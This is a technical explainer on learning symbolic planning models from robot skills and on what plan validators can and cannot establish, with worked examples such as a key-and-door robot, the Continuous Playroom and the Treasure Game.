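# Symbolic models learned from continuous control, and whether they make an agent's plans checkable

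## What it means to plan with symbols and to check a plan

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. A classical, symbolic planner works with true-or-false conditions ("the door is closed") and actions that change them ("open the door"). Robots instead receive camera images and joint angles and send motor commands many times a second. A plan written at that level would be a very long list of numbers, hard for a program to find and nearly useless to a human reader.

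A symbolic model of the robot's abilities connects the two levels. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote these models by hand, but more recent methods learn them from the robot's own experience. The models are attractive partly because people and programs can examine a short plan over named conditions before the robot moves. The value of examining the plan depends on how the model's conditions and actions relate to what the robot senses and does.

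### A robot, a key and a door

Suppose a robot stands in a room with a closed, locked door. The key hangs on a hook on the wall, and the task is to open the door.

The *low-level state* is the full description of the robot and the room as real numbers: the angle of each joint, the position of the robot's base, the position of the key, and the angle of the door on its hinge. Engineers simplify planning by giving the robot *skills*, which are controllers that can start in some low-level states, run for a while and stop. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, the usual term is "option". The states in which a skill can start form its *initiation set*, and the states in which it can end form its *effect set*. For a skill that unlocks the door, the initiation set might contain every state in which the robot stands close to the lock and grips the key by its head. The effect set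 would contain states in which the bolt is drawn back. A robot can often tell whether a skill can start now without a list of all the states in which it could start. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) assume this in *From Skills to Symbols*.

Once the skills exist, the agent can ignore most of the low-level detail when choosing what to do next. Konidaris and colleagues illustrate this with three versions of a key-and-lock task, set in a small grid, a larger grid and the world of a real robot. Each version is harder than the one before for an agent without skills, but an agent with skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and using it can plan in all three with the same four true-or-false variables. These are whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open.

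A named condition of this kind is a *predicate*. Konidaris and colleagues define such a symbol as a name for a set of low-level states, together with a test the robot can run to decide whether its current state is in the set. The set, or the test, is the predicate's *grounding*. The grounding of `door-closed` could be all states with a hinge angle below one degree. A robot that sees the door only through a camera needs a classifier over pixels instead. The image doesn't mark the boundary between "closed" and "open", so a designer or a learning method has to set it.

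### Writing the model down

An *operator* describes a skill in terms of predicates: the ones it requires (its preconditions) and the ones it changes (its effects). The standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Researchers proposed it as a common standard in 1998, according to Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, and most general-purpose planners now take it as input. In slightly simplified PDDL the door problem needs five operators, the last of which extends an example from Konidaris and colleagues:

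```
(:action go-to-hook
  :precondition ()
  :effect (and (at-hook) (not (at-door))))

(:action pick-up-key
  :precondition (and (at-hook) (key-on-hook))
  :effect (and (holding-key) (not (key-on-hook))))

(:action go-to-door
  :precondition ()
  :effect (and (at-door) (not (at-hook))))

(:action unlock-door
  :precondition (and (at-door) (holding-key))
  :effect (door-unlocked))

(:action open-door
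  :precondition (and (at-door) (door-unlocked) (door-closed))
  :effect (not (door-closed)))
```

A full PDDL file would also declare the predicates and let operators take objects as parameters, so that one `open-door` could apply to every door in a building. The predicates and operators together make up the *symbolic model*. A particular problem adds a starting situation, here `key-on-hook` and `door-closed`, and a goal, here `not door-closed`.

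Two conventions keep these descriptions short. Under the closed-world assumption, any fact missing from the starting list counts as false. Any fact that an operator's effects do not mention stays as it was, so picking up the key leaves a closed door closed. The second convention comes from STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) for a mobile robot. An earlier planner had needed a separate axiom for each thing that an action left unchanged. The technical note *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), which preceded the published paper, proposed listing only the changes and assuming that the rest persists.

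*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) includes a table of seven operators, among them one for going through a door from one room into the next. Each has a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add, all of which Fikes and Nilsson supplied by hand. As late as 2018, Konidaris and colleagues wrote that a designer had almost always given the robot at least its vocabulary of symbols. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral dissertation on robots that combine learning with planning, Quartey (2026) similarly writes that building and maintaining such descriptions across varied environments takes substantial engineering, which limits where they can be used. Learning is meant to remove the work of writing operators by hand, which requires understanding the controller well enough to state when it works and what it changes, and revising the operator when the controller changes.

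### How a plan validator works

A planner that searches the model above could return the plan `go-to-hook`, `pick-up-key`, `go-to-door`, `unlock-door`, `open-door`. A *plan validator* is a separate program that takes a model and a finished plan and decides whether the plan is valid. It does no searching. It holds a set *s* of the facts that are currently true, begins with the starting list, and goes through the plan one operator at a time. For each operator *A* it tests whether all the preconditions are in the set, Pre(*A*) ⊆ *s*. If one is missing, the validator rejects the plan. Otherwise it removes the facts that the operator deletes and then puts in those that the operator adds:

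*s*′ = (*s* \ Del(*A*)) ∪ Add(*A*)

For the door plan the run looks like this:

| Step | Preconditions tested | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | `key-on-hook`, `door-closed` |
| `go-to-hook` | none | `key-on-hook`, `door-closed`, `at-hook` |
| `pick-up-key` | `at-hook`, `key-on-hook` | `door-closed`, `at-hook`, `holding-key` |
| `go-to-door` | none | `door-closed`, `holding-key`, `at-door` |
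| `unlock-door` | `at-door`, `holding-key` | `door-closed`, `holding-key`, `at-door`, `door-unlocked` |
| `open-door` | `at-door`, `door-unlocked`, `door-closed` | `holding-key`, `at-door`, `door-unlocked` |

After the last step, the validator tests the goal. `door-closed` is no longer in the set, so the goal holds and the plan is valid. The shorter plan `go-to-door`, `open-door` fails at its second step because `door-unlocked` is missing. A plan that ends with `unlock-door` passes every precondition test but fails the goal test.

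The best-known validator is VAL, which checked the several thousand plans that competitors produced for the third International Planning Competition. Howey and colleagues later extended it to handle quantities that change continuously during an action, such as a battery's charge. Checking plans that involve such quantities requires more than the set operation above.

A validator is a program and can have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL accepted some wrong plans. A precondition `(P OA OB)` passed the test when the state contained only `(P O AOB)`, a different fact whose arguments spell the same letters when run together. They defined a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs, and proved that their own validator accepts a plan exactly when the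 problem is well formed and the plan meets the definition. Their validator runs at speeds comparable to VAL's. A user still has to trust the unverified code that reads the input and displays the result, Isabelle itself, and the definition, which takes about 50 lines compared with 224 for the corresponding part of VAL. Simple plans like the one in the door example can therefore be checked reliably, and the harder problems lie in what the check assumes.

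### What a valid plan leaves open

*Plan validity* is relative to a symbolic model. In 1987, the logician Vladimir Lifschitz worked out what else must hold for a valid plan to work. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) conceded in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that until then their own treatment of what actions leave unchanged had been "vague and flawed".

*Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, a file of machine-checked proofs for Isabelle, contains a version of Lifschitz's theorem. Its first main assumption is that the starting description is true of the actual starting state, and that every fact the description leaves out is false. The second is that each operator describes its action correctly. Whenever the preconditions hold, the action can be carried out. Afterwards the added facts hold, the deleted facts do not (unless the operator also adds them), and all other facts are unchanged. Under these assumptions,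 every plan that passes the check can be executed to the end, and the final set of facts is true of the resulting state. The proof shows, one step at a time, that after each action the assumptions still hold for the rest of the plan.

No validator tests these assumptions. In the door example, they can fail at the start if the robot's classifier for `door-unlocked` returns "true" for a locked door. A plan without the key then passes the check. The closed-world assumption can cause another error, because it counts any fact missing from the symbolic state as false. As Quartey points out, failing to detect an object is no evidence that the object is absent.

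A skill may also fail to produce the effects its operator lists. For example, `unlock-door` may run out of time and stop with the bolt still in place. Or the preconditions may be too coarse, because many low-level states share one symbolic description and the skill may work from only some of them. `at-door` and `holding-key` are both true when the robot grips the key by the wrong end, but that state is outside the unlocking skill's initiation set.

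In an early and rather extreme case, STRIPS produced a plan that SRI's robot could not carry out. The task was to turn on a light switch high on a wall, and the plan was to push a box under the switch, climb onto the box and turn on the light. Fikes and Nilsson added in a footnote that the robot could neither climb boxes nor turn on light switches. Their retrospective reports that even on tasks within the robot's abilities, the state after an action often differed from the one the planner had predicted. The group therefore wrote an execution monitor, a program that tested after each step whether the facts needed by the rest of the plan held. If they did not, it repeated earlier steps or called for a new plan. The monitor could respond to a failed action, but it took the sensor readings as given and so had no protection against a wrong one.

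A valid plan can still be wrong if the goal leaves out part of what the person wanted. For example, if the person wanted the robot to let in a visitor and then lock the door again, a plan that leaves the door open all night with the key in the robot's gripper still satisfies the goal `not door-closed`. A goal about the final state also places no limits on what happens along the way.

### Auditing and formal checking

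People who call a plan checkable may mean that it can be audited or that it can be formally checked. In *auditing*, a person reads the model or the plan and judges whether it is right. In *formal checking*, a procedure proves a property, such as that a plan is valid or that the robot never enters a certain room.

Someone who reads `unlock-door` might notice that the house has two keys and that the operator does not require the right one. A validator cannot detect this problem, because the model does not include a second key. But people are bad at following hundreds of steps, and Abdulaziz and Lammich regard validation by hand as infeasible for long plans in large systems. Howey and colleagues combined human judgment with automatic validation in a project on space operations. Human planners drew up a plan, VAL reported where it failed and suggested repairs, and the planners tried again. They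 kept people in the process partly because some goals are political or secret, or too ambiguous to write in any planning language.

Auditing depends on meaningful names, but formal checking does not. If someone renames `door-closed` to `p4` throughout the model and the plan, the validator returns the same result, but a human reader can no longer tell what the plan is about. Handwritten models have readable names because a person thinks of each condition before writing the test for it. A learned predicate often starts as a classifier over sensor readings and is named later or never. The name can also be wrong, and if a test labelled `door-closed` actually responds to how dark the doorway is, someone auditing the plan by reading it would not notice the error.

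Measuring how well the model fits the robot requires running the skills and counting the outcomes, which neither planning nor checking a plan does. Quartey makes the same distinction between formal reasoning, which establishes properties within a model, and empirical evaluation, which examines how well the model corresponds to the environment.

### Three meanings of "sound"

Papers in this area often describe a model as "sound", but the word's meaning varies between them. Suppose `go-to-door` actually leaves the robot anywhere within 10 cm of a mark on the floor.

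For Konidaris and colleagues a model is sound if, after any plan, the set of low-level states it predicts equals the set of states in which the agent could actually be. A model of `go-to-door` would have to predict a radius of 10 cm, neither 9 nor 11. Call such a model *exact*. (They also prove which symbols a robot needs for planning, given its skills.)

In Lifschitz's theorem, soundness means that any plan the check accepts can be executed and has the predicted result. This report calls a model *plan-sound* if every plan that is valid in it also works on the robot. A model in which no plan is valid is trivially plan-sound, so it also matters whether the model is *complete*, meaning that every plan that would work can be found in it.

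Researchers who verify physical systems use "sound" in yet another way. They call an abstraction sound if it is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it allows at least everything the real system can do. A model in which the robot can stop anywhere within 15 cm of the mark is an example. Over-approximations suit proofs of safety. If a staircase begins 20 cm from the mark, a proof that the robot in the model never stops on the stairs also holds for the real robot, because the model includes every point where the real robot can stop. Finite abstractions, which divide a continuous space into finitely many regions, rely on this property.

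The differences matter when another skill follows. Suppose `unlock-door` works from anywhere within 12 cm of the mark. The real robot always stops within 10 cm, so the plan works, and an exact model predicts this. With the 15 cm over-approximation, a cautious planner, which requires success from every state the model allows, rejects the plan. This planner may reject plans that work, but it accepts none that fail. A hopeful planner, which requires success from at least one allowed state, accepts the plan and happens to be right. If `unlock-door` worked only from a spot between 12 and 14 cm from the mark, the hopeful planner would accept a plan that always fails.

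Learning from a limited number of trials tends to produce the opposite error, a predicted effect set that is too small. For example, the robot may have stopped within 8 cm of the mark in every trial so far, and the model may treat those stops as the whole effect set. If `unlock-door` requires the robot to be within 9 cm, even the cautious planner then accepts the plan, but the robot sometimes stops too far away to turn the key.

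## When symbols derived from skills are exactly right

Before a robot can learn operators, it must determine which conditions are worth naming. In *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2014) showed that the robot's skills and environment determine which sets of low-level states a planner needs symbols for, and that a program can work out those sets. Their longer 2018 article develops this theory more fully for plans that must work with certainty, then generalizes it to plans that work with some probability.

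### Checking a plan with sets of states

A plan here is a list of skills *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ together with a set *Z* of low-level states in which the robot might start. The plan is *feasible* if the robot can run all the skills in order with probability 1 from every state in *Z*. To handle goals, Konidaris and colleagues add a dummy skill to the end of the plan. This skill does nothing and can start only in goal states, so the original plan reaches the goal with certainty exactly when the extended plan is feasible.

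The central definition is the *image* of a set of states *X* under a skill *o*. It contains every state in which the robot could end up after running the skill from somewhere in *X*:

Im(*X*, *o*) = {*s*′ : *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *o*) > 0 for some *s* in *X*}

The feasibility test for a plan tracks the set of states the robot might be in, starting with *Z*₀ = *Z*. At step *j*, it checks that the next skill can start from every state in the set, *Z*ⱼ₋₁ ⊆ *I*(*o*ⱼ), where *I*(*o*) is the initiation set of *o*. It then computes the new set, *Z*ⱼ = Im(*Z*ⱼ₋₁, *o*ⱼ). The plan is feasible if and only if every check succeeds.

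For the robot that carries the key to the door, the image under `go-to-door` is the set of states in which the robot is holding the key and is within 10 cm of the mark. The check for `unlock-door` succeeds if that skill works anywhere within 12 cm of the mark. It fails if the skill works only within 9 cm, even when the robot stops farther away than that in just one run in a thousand.

So a representation that can express initiation sets and images is sufficient for judging any plan. Konidaris and colleagues argue that it is also necessary, because the test is an if-and-only-if condition and any other correct test must agree with it at every pair of successive skills. They concede in the 2014 paper that a shortcut may give the same answers in a particular environment. For example, if every skill flipped bits that recorded which skills could run next, a planner could read the bits instead.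 But they reply that an adversary could construct another environment in which the shortcut gives a wrong answer. The representation is therefore necessary for a method that has to work in every environment, but a particular robot may need less.

The test also covers every possible outcome of a skill, including failures. Quartey warns that an initiation set and a stopping rule are not interchangeable with symbolic preconditions and successful effects. If `unlock-door` can start with a worn key but occasionally jams, its image includes states with the bolt still in place, so no feasible plan can follow it with `open-door`. A designer would have to restrict the initiation set to states from which the skill always succeeds, or make the skill retry until it does. Konidaris and colleagues defend the assumption of certainty by arguing that many robot skills use feedback, which corrects for small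 disturbances.

Because the symbols come from the skills, they need not match the conditions a person would choose. In the 2014 paper's example, a robot whose skills drive it to the middle of each wall of a room needs symbols such as "at the left wall". If its skills instead follow a wall until it meets another, the same robot in the same room needs symbols for the corners. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) adds that new skills require a new representation. Anyone who had audited the old model would then have to audit the new one.

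### When a skill's starting point stops mattering

Computing a skill's image can be arbitrarily hard. A skill might send each starting state to a different, unrelated end state, and describing its image would take an infinite list. The theory is practical for skills whose images have a simple form.

Many skills drive the robot towards a small target region wherever it starts. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) traces this idea to robotics work of the 1980s and 1990s, which treated a controller as a funnel with a broad mouth and a narrow spout. A robot can run two controllers in sequence if the spout of the first lies inside the mouth of the second. In the terms used here, the spout is the skill's effect set, the union of all its possible images.

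It would be convenient to use the effect set in place of the image, since each skill has only one. Konidaris and colleagues give two conditions that permit this. Under the *strong subgoal condition*, the image equals the effect set for every set of starting states:

Im(*X*, *o*) = Effect(*o*) for all *X* ⊆ *I*(*o*)

Under the *weak subgoal condition* the image may be smaller, but the difference never changes the result of a check. For every set of starting states *X* ⊆ *I*(*o*) and every skill *o*′ that might come next,

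Effect(*o*) ⊆ *I*(*o*′) if and only if Im(*X*, *o*) ⊆ *I*(*o*′)

Suppose the robot stops to the left of the mark when it comes from the left and to the right when it comes from the right. The strong condition fails because the stopping place depends on the start. The weak condition still holds if the only skill that can follow is `unlock-door` and it works within 12 cm of the mark on either side. If `unlock-door` works only from the left, the weak condition also fails.

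When all skills satisfy one of these conditions, the whole model can be represented as a graph. Each skill is a node, and an arrow runs from *o* to *o*′ if Effect(*o*) ⊆ *I*(*o*′). Building the graph takes about *n*² checks for *n* skills, after which the planner can discard the classifiers and just search for a path. However, the robot can plan only for goals that contain a complete effect set. For example, it can't plan to stand exactly on the mark if its best skill leaves it up to 10 cm away.

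A skill that fails both conditions can often be *partitioned*, or split into several skills that each satisfy one of them. Konidaris and colleagues give the example of a skill for walking through whichever door the robot is facing. Its outcome depends on the door, but if there are three doors, a designer can treat it as three skills, each with its own part of the initiation set. Partitioning is still used. *Synthesizing Evolving Symbolic Representations for Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes a system that must partition its learned skills before it can build operators.

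Partitioning doesn't always succeed, though. In *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024) proved that a model with finitely many abstract states can reproduce the outcomes of skills exactly if and only if the skills satisfy a stricter version of the strong condition, after splitting into finitely many parts where necessary. The stricter version also requires the probabilities of the end states to be independent of the start. A skill that moves the robot one step north can't be split to satisfy it, because the skill's end point shifts with its starting point. In their experiments, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris used skills of this kind to move a ball and a simulated four-legged robot, and learned a continuous abstract state instead of a list of symbols.

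### Skills that change only some of the variables

Few skills control everything in a room. `go-to-door` moves the robot's base but doesn't change the light switch, so its end state depends on how the switch was set beforehand. Konidaris and colleagues handle this with *abstract subgoal* skills. Each has a *mask*, a list of the variables it changes. The skill brings those variables into a target range regardless of their earlier values and leaves all others unchanged.

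The image then takes two operations. The first is a *projection*, which removes from a set every restriction on the masked variables. The second intersects the result with the skill's effect set:

Im(*X*, *o*) = Project(*X*, mask(*o*)) ∩ Effect(*o*)

If *X* contains the states with the robot by the hook and the light off, projecting out the robot's position leaves all states with the light off. The intersection then keeps only the states with the robot near the door. Keeping the light off through both steps is the geometric counterpart of the STRIPS convention that unmentioned facts persist. The strong abstract condition requires the formula to hold exactly for every *X*, while the weak one requires only that using the formula never changes whether another skill can come next.

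### Building operators for the Playroom

The main deterministic example is the Continuous Playroom, a simulated room in which an agent has three effectors (an eye, a hand and a marker). The room contains five objects (a light switch, a bell, a ball, a red button and a green button) and a monkey. The agent has 20 skills. Fifteen move an effector over an object, ending within 0.05 units of it horizontally and vertically, and the other five interact with an object. The low-level state is 33 numbers: the horizontal and vertical distances between every effector and every object, the perceived light level, the music volume and whether the monkey has cried out.

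Konidaris and colleagues first wrote the initiation and effect sets by hand, as small decision trees over these numbers. They had to partition the skill of moving the eye because its mask depends on whether the light is on. The perceived light level changes as the eye moves when the light is on, but stays at zero when the light is off.

A program did the rest in about half a second. It first grouped the variables into *factors*, where two variables share a factor if exactly the same skills change them. The 33 numbers formed six factors: one for each effector's ten distances, and one each for the light, the music and the monkey.

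Next the program created the symbols by splitting each effect set into pieces that each restrict one factor. This works when the factors are *independent* in the effect set, meaning that the set equals the intersection of its pieces. If they aren't, the program has to create a symbol for every combination of dependent factors that a later skill might overwrite, and the number of symbols can grow exponentially. Konidaris and colleagues call the worst case "potentially disastrous". In the Playroom all factors were independent and the program needed only 20 symbols, most of which correspond to one effector being over one object.

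The program then wrote the operators. A skill makes the symbols for its own effect set true. Symbols that concern only overwritten factors become false, and a symbol that the skill overwrites in part gives way to another symbol for the part that survives. To find the preconditions, the program tries combinations of symbols, intersects their groundings and keeps each combination that lies inside the skill's initiation set. For the green button the result was:

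```
(:action interact_greenbutton
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (symbol1) (symbol2) (symbol3))
  :effect (and (symbol17) (not (symbol18))))
```

The symbols' names mean nothing to a reader, but their groundings are easy to interpret. `symbol1` is true when the hand is within 0.05 units of the green button in both directions, `symbol2` is the same test for the eye, and `symbol3` is true when the light level is above zero. `symbol17` stands for a music volume between 0.3 and 1, and `symbol18` for silence. A person could audit this operator by reading five short trees. This works only because the input variables are meaningful, and a tree over camera pixels would be much harder to follow.

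In this theory, an abstract state stands for the intersection of the groundings of its true symbols, and false symbols place no restriction on it. `(not (symbol18))` therefore removes the restriction that the room is silent, and the restriction to states with music comes from `symbol17`. A reader who applies the closed-world assumption of ordinary planning would wrongly take the absence of `symbol18` to mean that the room is not silent.

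### Exact models and suitable models

For skills that satisfy the strong abstract condition, Konidaris and colleagues proved that each step of the symbolic model matches the real image. They sort the true symbols by whether the skill leaves them unchanged, overwrites them completely or overwrites them partly, then show that the operator has the same effect on each group as projection and intersection. If the abstract state before a step grounds to exactly the states the robot could be in, so does the abstract state after it. By induction, the model is exact for a plan of any length.

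Under the weak condition, the model loses this property. Konidaris and colleagues state that it is still *suitable*, meaning that after any plan it correctly predicts whether any given skill can run next. A suitable model may be wrong about where the robot is, but only in ways that don't affect planning. That would make it both plan-sound and complete.

This second claim has a gap when skills change only some variables, because the weak condition compares the two sets only for the next skill. Suppose `go-to-door` requires a folded arm and can end anywhere within 10 cm of the mark, but always ends within 5 cm when the robot comes from the hook. The next skill unfolds the arm, and a third, `turn-key`, requires an unfolded arm and a robot within 5 cm of the mark. Directly after `go-to-door` the arm is folded, so `turn-key` can't run from any state in either set, and the weak condition holds.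 Once the arm is unfolded, a robot that came from the hook can always turn the key, but the plan is rejected because the model still includes distances up to 10 cm.

If the masks and effect sets are correct, the states the model predicts always include every state the robot could reach. The model can therefore err only by including states the robot could not reach. Because it over-approximates, it stays plan-sound even where it is not complete.

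The two versions of the Playroom satisfy different conditions. In the 2014 paper, an effector stops at a point chosen uniformly at random within 0.05 units of its target. In the 2018 article, the stopping point depends on the direction of approach, which breaks the strong condition. The agent can do the same things next in either version, because it can interact with an object from anywhere within those 0.05 units.

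Konidaris and colleagues posed three planning problems, each starting with the light off, the music off and the monkey silent. The hardest is making the monkey cry out, which takes 13 steps. The agent has to throw the ball at the bell in the dark while music plays, but it can press the green button that starts the music only when the light is on. It first moves its eye and hand to the switch and turns on the light, then moves both to the green button and starts the music. Next it moves both back to the switch and turns off the light. Finally, it moves its eye and hand to the ball and its marker to the bell, and throws the ball.

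They gave the generated PDDL file to FF, a standard planner, and compared it with a simple breadth-first planner that worked on the decision trees directly:

| Goal | Steps in plan | FF with symbols | States visited | Breadth-first with grounding sets | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 3 | 1.99 ms | 4 | 1.35 s | 199 |
| Music on | 6 | 2.30 ms | 9 | 2.12 s | 362 |
| Monkey cries | 13 | 2.77 ms | 30 | 3.15 s | 667 |

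FF was about a thousand times faster, but only part of this speedup came from the symbols. On the longest problem, it visited about 22 times fewer states because its search strategy was better, and it took about one-fiftieth of the time on each state. The stronger result is that each plan is guaranteed to work from every state in the start set, for any arrangement of the room. Konidaris and colleagues knew of no planner based on sampled trajectories that could offer the same guarantee.

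### What happens when the sets are learned

The guarantee depends on people having written down the initiation and effect sets correctly. *SkillWrapper* (2025), which presents a method for learning predicates, describes a perfect model of these sets as an idealized target. Konidaris and colleagues tested how close ordinary learning would come to it. They ran skills at random in newly generated Playrooms, collected 5,000 positive and negative examples for each set, and trained decision trees on them. For an initiation set, the examples were states in which the skill could or could not run. For an effect set, the positive examples were states in which the skill had stopped, and the negative examples were states it had passed through on the way.

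The trees look right to a reader. The tree for pressing the green button roughly requires the hand and eye to be over the button and the light to be on. The tree for moving the marker to the red button has limits that round to ±0.050 in both directions. But the green-button tree requires the hand's horizontal distance to be between about −0.0497 and 0.0459, and several other limits are also near 0.045. Konidaris and colleagues concluded that sets learned this way were unsuitable for building a symbolic model, even though the simulator had no sensor noise.

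A simplified one-dimensional version shows why. The skill that moves the hand actually ends between −0.05 and 0.05, and pressing the button actually works from anywhere in that same interval, so the true effect set just fits inside the true initiation set. If the learned effect set is still ±0.05 but the learned initiation set is ±0.045, the effect set no longer fits, and the model yields no plan for pressing the button.

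If the hand stops uniformly at random, 90% of its stops lie inside even the learned initiation set, and the button actually works every time. Yet the plan fails the set-based test, just as a plan that could never work would. This is one reason Konidaris and colleagues later replaced sets with probabilities.

The error in this example makes the planner miss a good plan, but other errors can make it accept a bad one. The table also has a second button that is harder to press and works only when the hand is within 0.04 units of it. If the hand's stopping position is uniformly distributed within ±0.05 units of this button, the hand misses it one time in five.

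| Error in learning | True effect set | True initiation set | Learned effect set | Learned initiation set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation set too narrow | ±0.050 | ±0.050 | ±0.050 | ±0.045 | rejects a plan that always works |
| Effect set too wide | ±0.050 | ±0.050 | ±0.055 | ±0.050 | rejects a plan that always works |
| Initiation set too wide | ±0.050 | ±0.040 | ±0.050 | ±0.052 | accepts a plan that sometimes fails |
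| Effect set too narrow | ±0.050 | ±0.040 | ±0.038 | ±0.040 | accepts a plan that sometimes fails |

The general rule follows from a chain of inclusions. Write *E* and *I* for the true effect and initiation sets and *Ê* and *Î* for the learned ones. If every error is on the cautious side, then *E* ⊆ *Ê* and *Î* ⊆ *I*. Whenever the learned sets pass the test *Ê* ⊆ *Î*, it follows that

*E* ⊆ *Ê* ⊆ *Î* ⊆ *I*

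and the true sets pass it as well. Such a model is plan-sound, though not necessarily complete. If every error is on the other side, the model contains every plan that works, mixed with others that don't.

Masks follow the same pattern. If the mask for moving the hand to the ball omitted the hand's distance from the green button, the model would still place the hand over the button after the hand had moved away, and would accept a plan to press the button next. Listing a variable that the skill doesn't change only discards information, which can make the planner reject good plans.

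Ordinary classifiers can err in both directions. Most of the green-button tree's limits are slightly too narrow, but it accepts horizontal offsets between the eye and the button down to −0.065 units, well outside the true limit of −0.05. An agent with this tree could therefore miss some plans that work and accept others that fail. More data would bring the limits closer to the true ones, but when two true intervals coincide, as they do here, even a tiny error can reverse the answer.

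Running the robot exposes some of these errors much more readily than others. If an initiation set is too wide, the agent eventually tries the skill from a bad state and sees it fail. If the set is too narrow, the agent never tries the skill from the excluded states, so it gets no evidence that the skill would have worked there. In 2023, Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues described this in *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* as a pessimistic bias in agents that learn a skill and its initiation set together. The sets mostly shrink, even while the skill improves. When the skill is fixed, as in the Playroom, they consider it sound to train a classifier on recorded successes and failures.

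A shrinking initiation set also harms the skills that lead into it. *Robustly Learning Composable Options in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bagaria, Senthil and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that build a chain of skills backwards from a goal, with each new skill aiming for the initiation set of the one after it. When that set shrinks, the earlier skill may end outside it and the chain breaks. To prevent this, the agent learns two classifiers for each initiation set. The pessimistic classifier covers only states where success is very likely, and the preceding skill uses it as its target. The optimistic classifier determines when the agent may try the skill, so that it keeps collecting evidence near the boundary. In a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot, using two classifiers made the chains more reliable than using one. The pessimistic classifier protects the plan by erring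 towards excluding usable states, but it is estimated from data and not proven to lie inside the true initiation set.

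## Symbols as probability distributions, in a game and on a robot

In the Playroom, learning a limit of 0.045 units instead of the true 0.05 could make a plan that always works look impossible. *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2015) replaced sets of states with probability distributions, so that a small learning error usually causes only a small error in the estimated chance that a plan works. Probabilities also let a planner distinguish rare outcomes of a skill from common ones and compare plans that don't always work.

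The longer 2018 article applies the new method to a real robot. It includes every operator the robot learned, so a reader can audit the whole model.

### The probability that a plan can run

The earlier theory used sets to represent both where the robot might be and where a skill can start. The new theory uses a different kind of symbol for each. A *distributional symbol* names a probability distribution over low-level states and describes where the robot might be. After `go-to-door`, for example, the distribution might put most of its weight within 5 cm of the mark and very little about 10 cm away. A *conditional symbol* names a function that gives the probability that a condition holds in each low-level state. A precondition is a conditional symbol whose condition is that the skill can start.

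The probabilities in a conditional symbol express the agent's ignorance. A skill either can or can't start in a given state, but the agent has visited only some states and must guess about the others.

Suppose the robot starts in a state drawn from a distribution *Z*₀ and runs the skills *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ. Write *p*ⱼ(*s*) for the probability that skill *o*ⱼ can start in state *s*. The probability that the whole plan can run is

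*P*(plan) = ∏ⱼ₌₁ⁿ ∫ *p*ⱼ(*s*) *Z*ⱼ₋₁(*s*) d*s*

Each integral averages *p*ⱼ over the states the robot might be in when it reaches step *j*. After the step, the calculation replaces the old distribution with the skill's probabilistic image:

*Z*ⱼ(*s*′) = ∫ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *o*ⱼ) *p*ⱼ(*s*) *Z*ⱼ₋₁(*s*) d*s* ÷ ∫ *p*ⱼ(*s*) *Z*ⱼ₋₁(*s*) d*s*

The division restricts the new distribution to cases where the skill could start. Each factor is therefore conditional on all the earlier steps having run, so multiplying the factors does not assume that the steps succeed or fail independently. As before, a dummy skill at the end of the plan stands for the goal.

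The formula gives a probability of 0.9 for the Playroom plan that the set-based test wrongly rejected. The true value is 1, but a planner can still use the estimate. The formula still overestimates some plans. For the harder button, whose learned initiation set was too wide, it gives 1 for a plan that fails one time in five.

### What the formula assumes

Konidaris and colleagues proved that preconditions and images of this kind are enough to compute the probability for any plan. The theorem assumes that the low-level state contains everything that affects what happens next. It also takes the symbols as given, so the computed probabilities are only as accurate as the learned classifiers and distributions.

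Computing the image exactly is usually too hard, so the agent uses one fixed effect distribution for each skill. This requires each skill to satisfy a probabilistic version of the subgoal conditions. In the strong form, the probabilities of the end states don't depend on the state where the skill starts.

For a skill that changes only some variables, the calculation multiplies the effect distribution by the old distribution of the unchanged variables. This treats the two groups as statistically independent after the skill runs. Suppose the robot stops within 5 cm of the mark when its gripper is empty and within 10 cm when it carries the key. The multiplication discards this connection between the key and the robot's distance from the mark after `go-to-door`. The model therefore overestimates the chance of unlocking the door, because the robot always has the key when it does that.

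The formula also treats the agent's lack of knowledge as if it were randomness in the world. Suppose the agent has rarely been at a certain door, and its classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that `open-door` can start there. The formula then gives a plan that opens this door five times a probability of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. But if the skill can start there once, it can start there every time, so the agent should give the plan a probability of 0.9.

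### The Treasure Game

Konidaris and colleagues first tested the method in a video game called the Treasure Game. An agent moves through a 528-by-528-pixel maze of ladders, ledges and doors to fetch a treasure and carry it back to the start. Two handles control a pair of doors, one of which is closed at any time. A third door needs a key. The low-level state consists of nine numbers: the positions of the agent, key and treasure, the angles of the handles, and the state of the lock. The agent has nine skills, such as climbing a ladder, jumping left, and interacting with whatever is in front of it.

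The agent ran 100 randomly chosen skills in a row and repeated this 40 times, for 4,000 executions. To partition the skills so that the subgoal conditions roughly held, it sorted each skill's executions by which variables had changed, then clustered the end states. Each cluster became a candidate skill. If two candidates had substantially overlapping start states, the agent merged them into one skill with two possible outcomes, because the same situation could evidently lead to either. The share of executions in each cluster gave the outcome probabilities.

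This produced 39 partitioned skills. One of them, jumping left from the top of a certain block, lands the agent on a ledge 53% of the time and on the floor below 47% of the time. Another is pulling a handle, which the game's code moves all the way with probability 0.8. The agent estimated this probability as 0.795.

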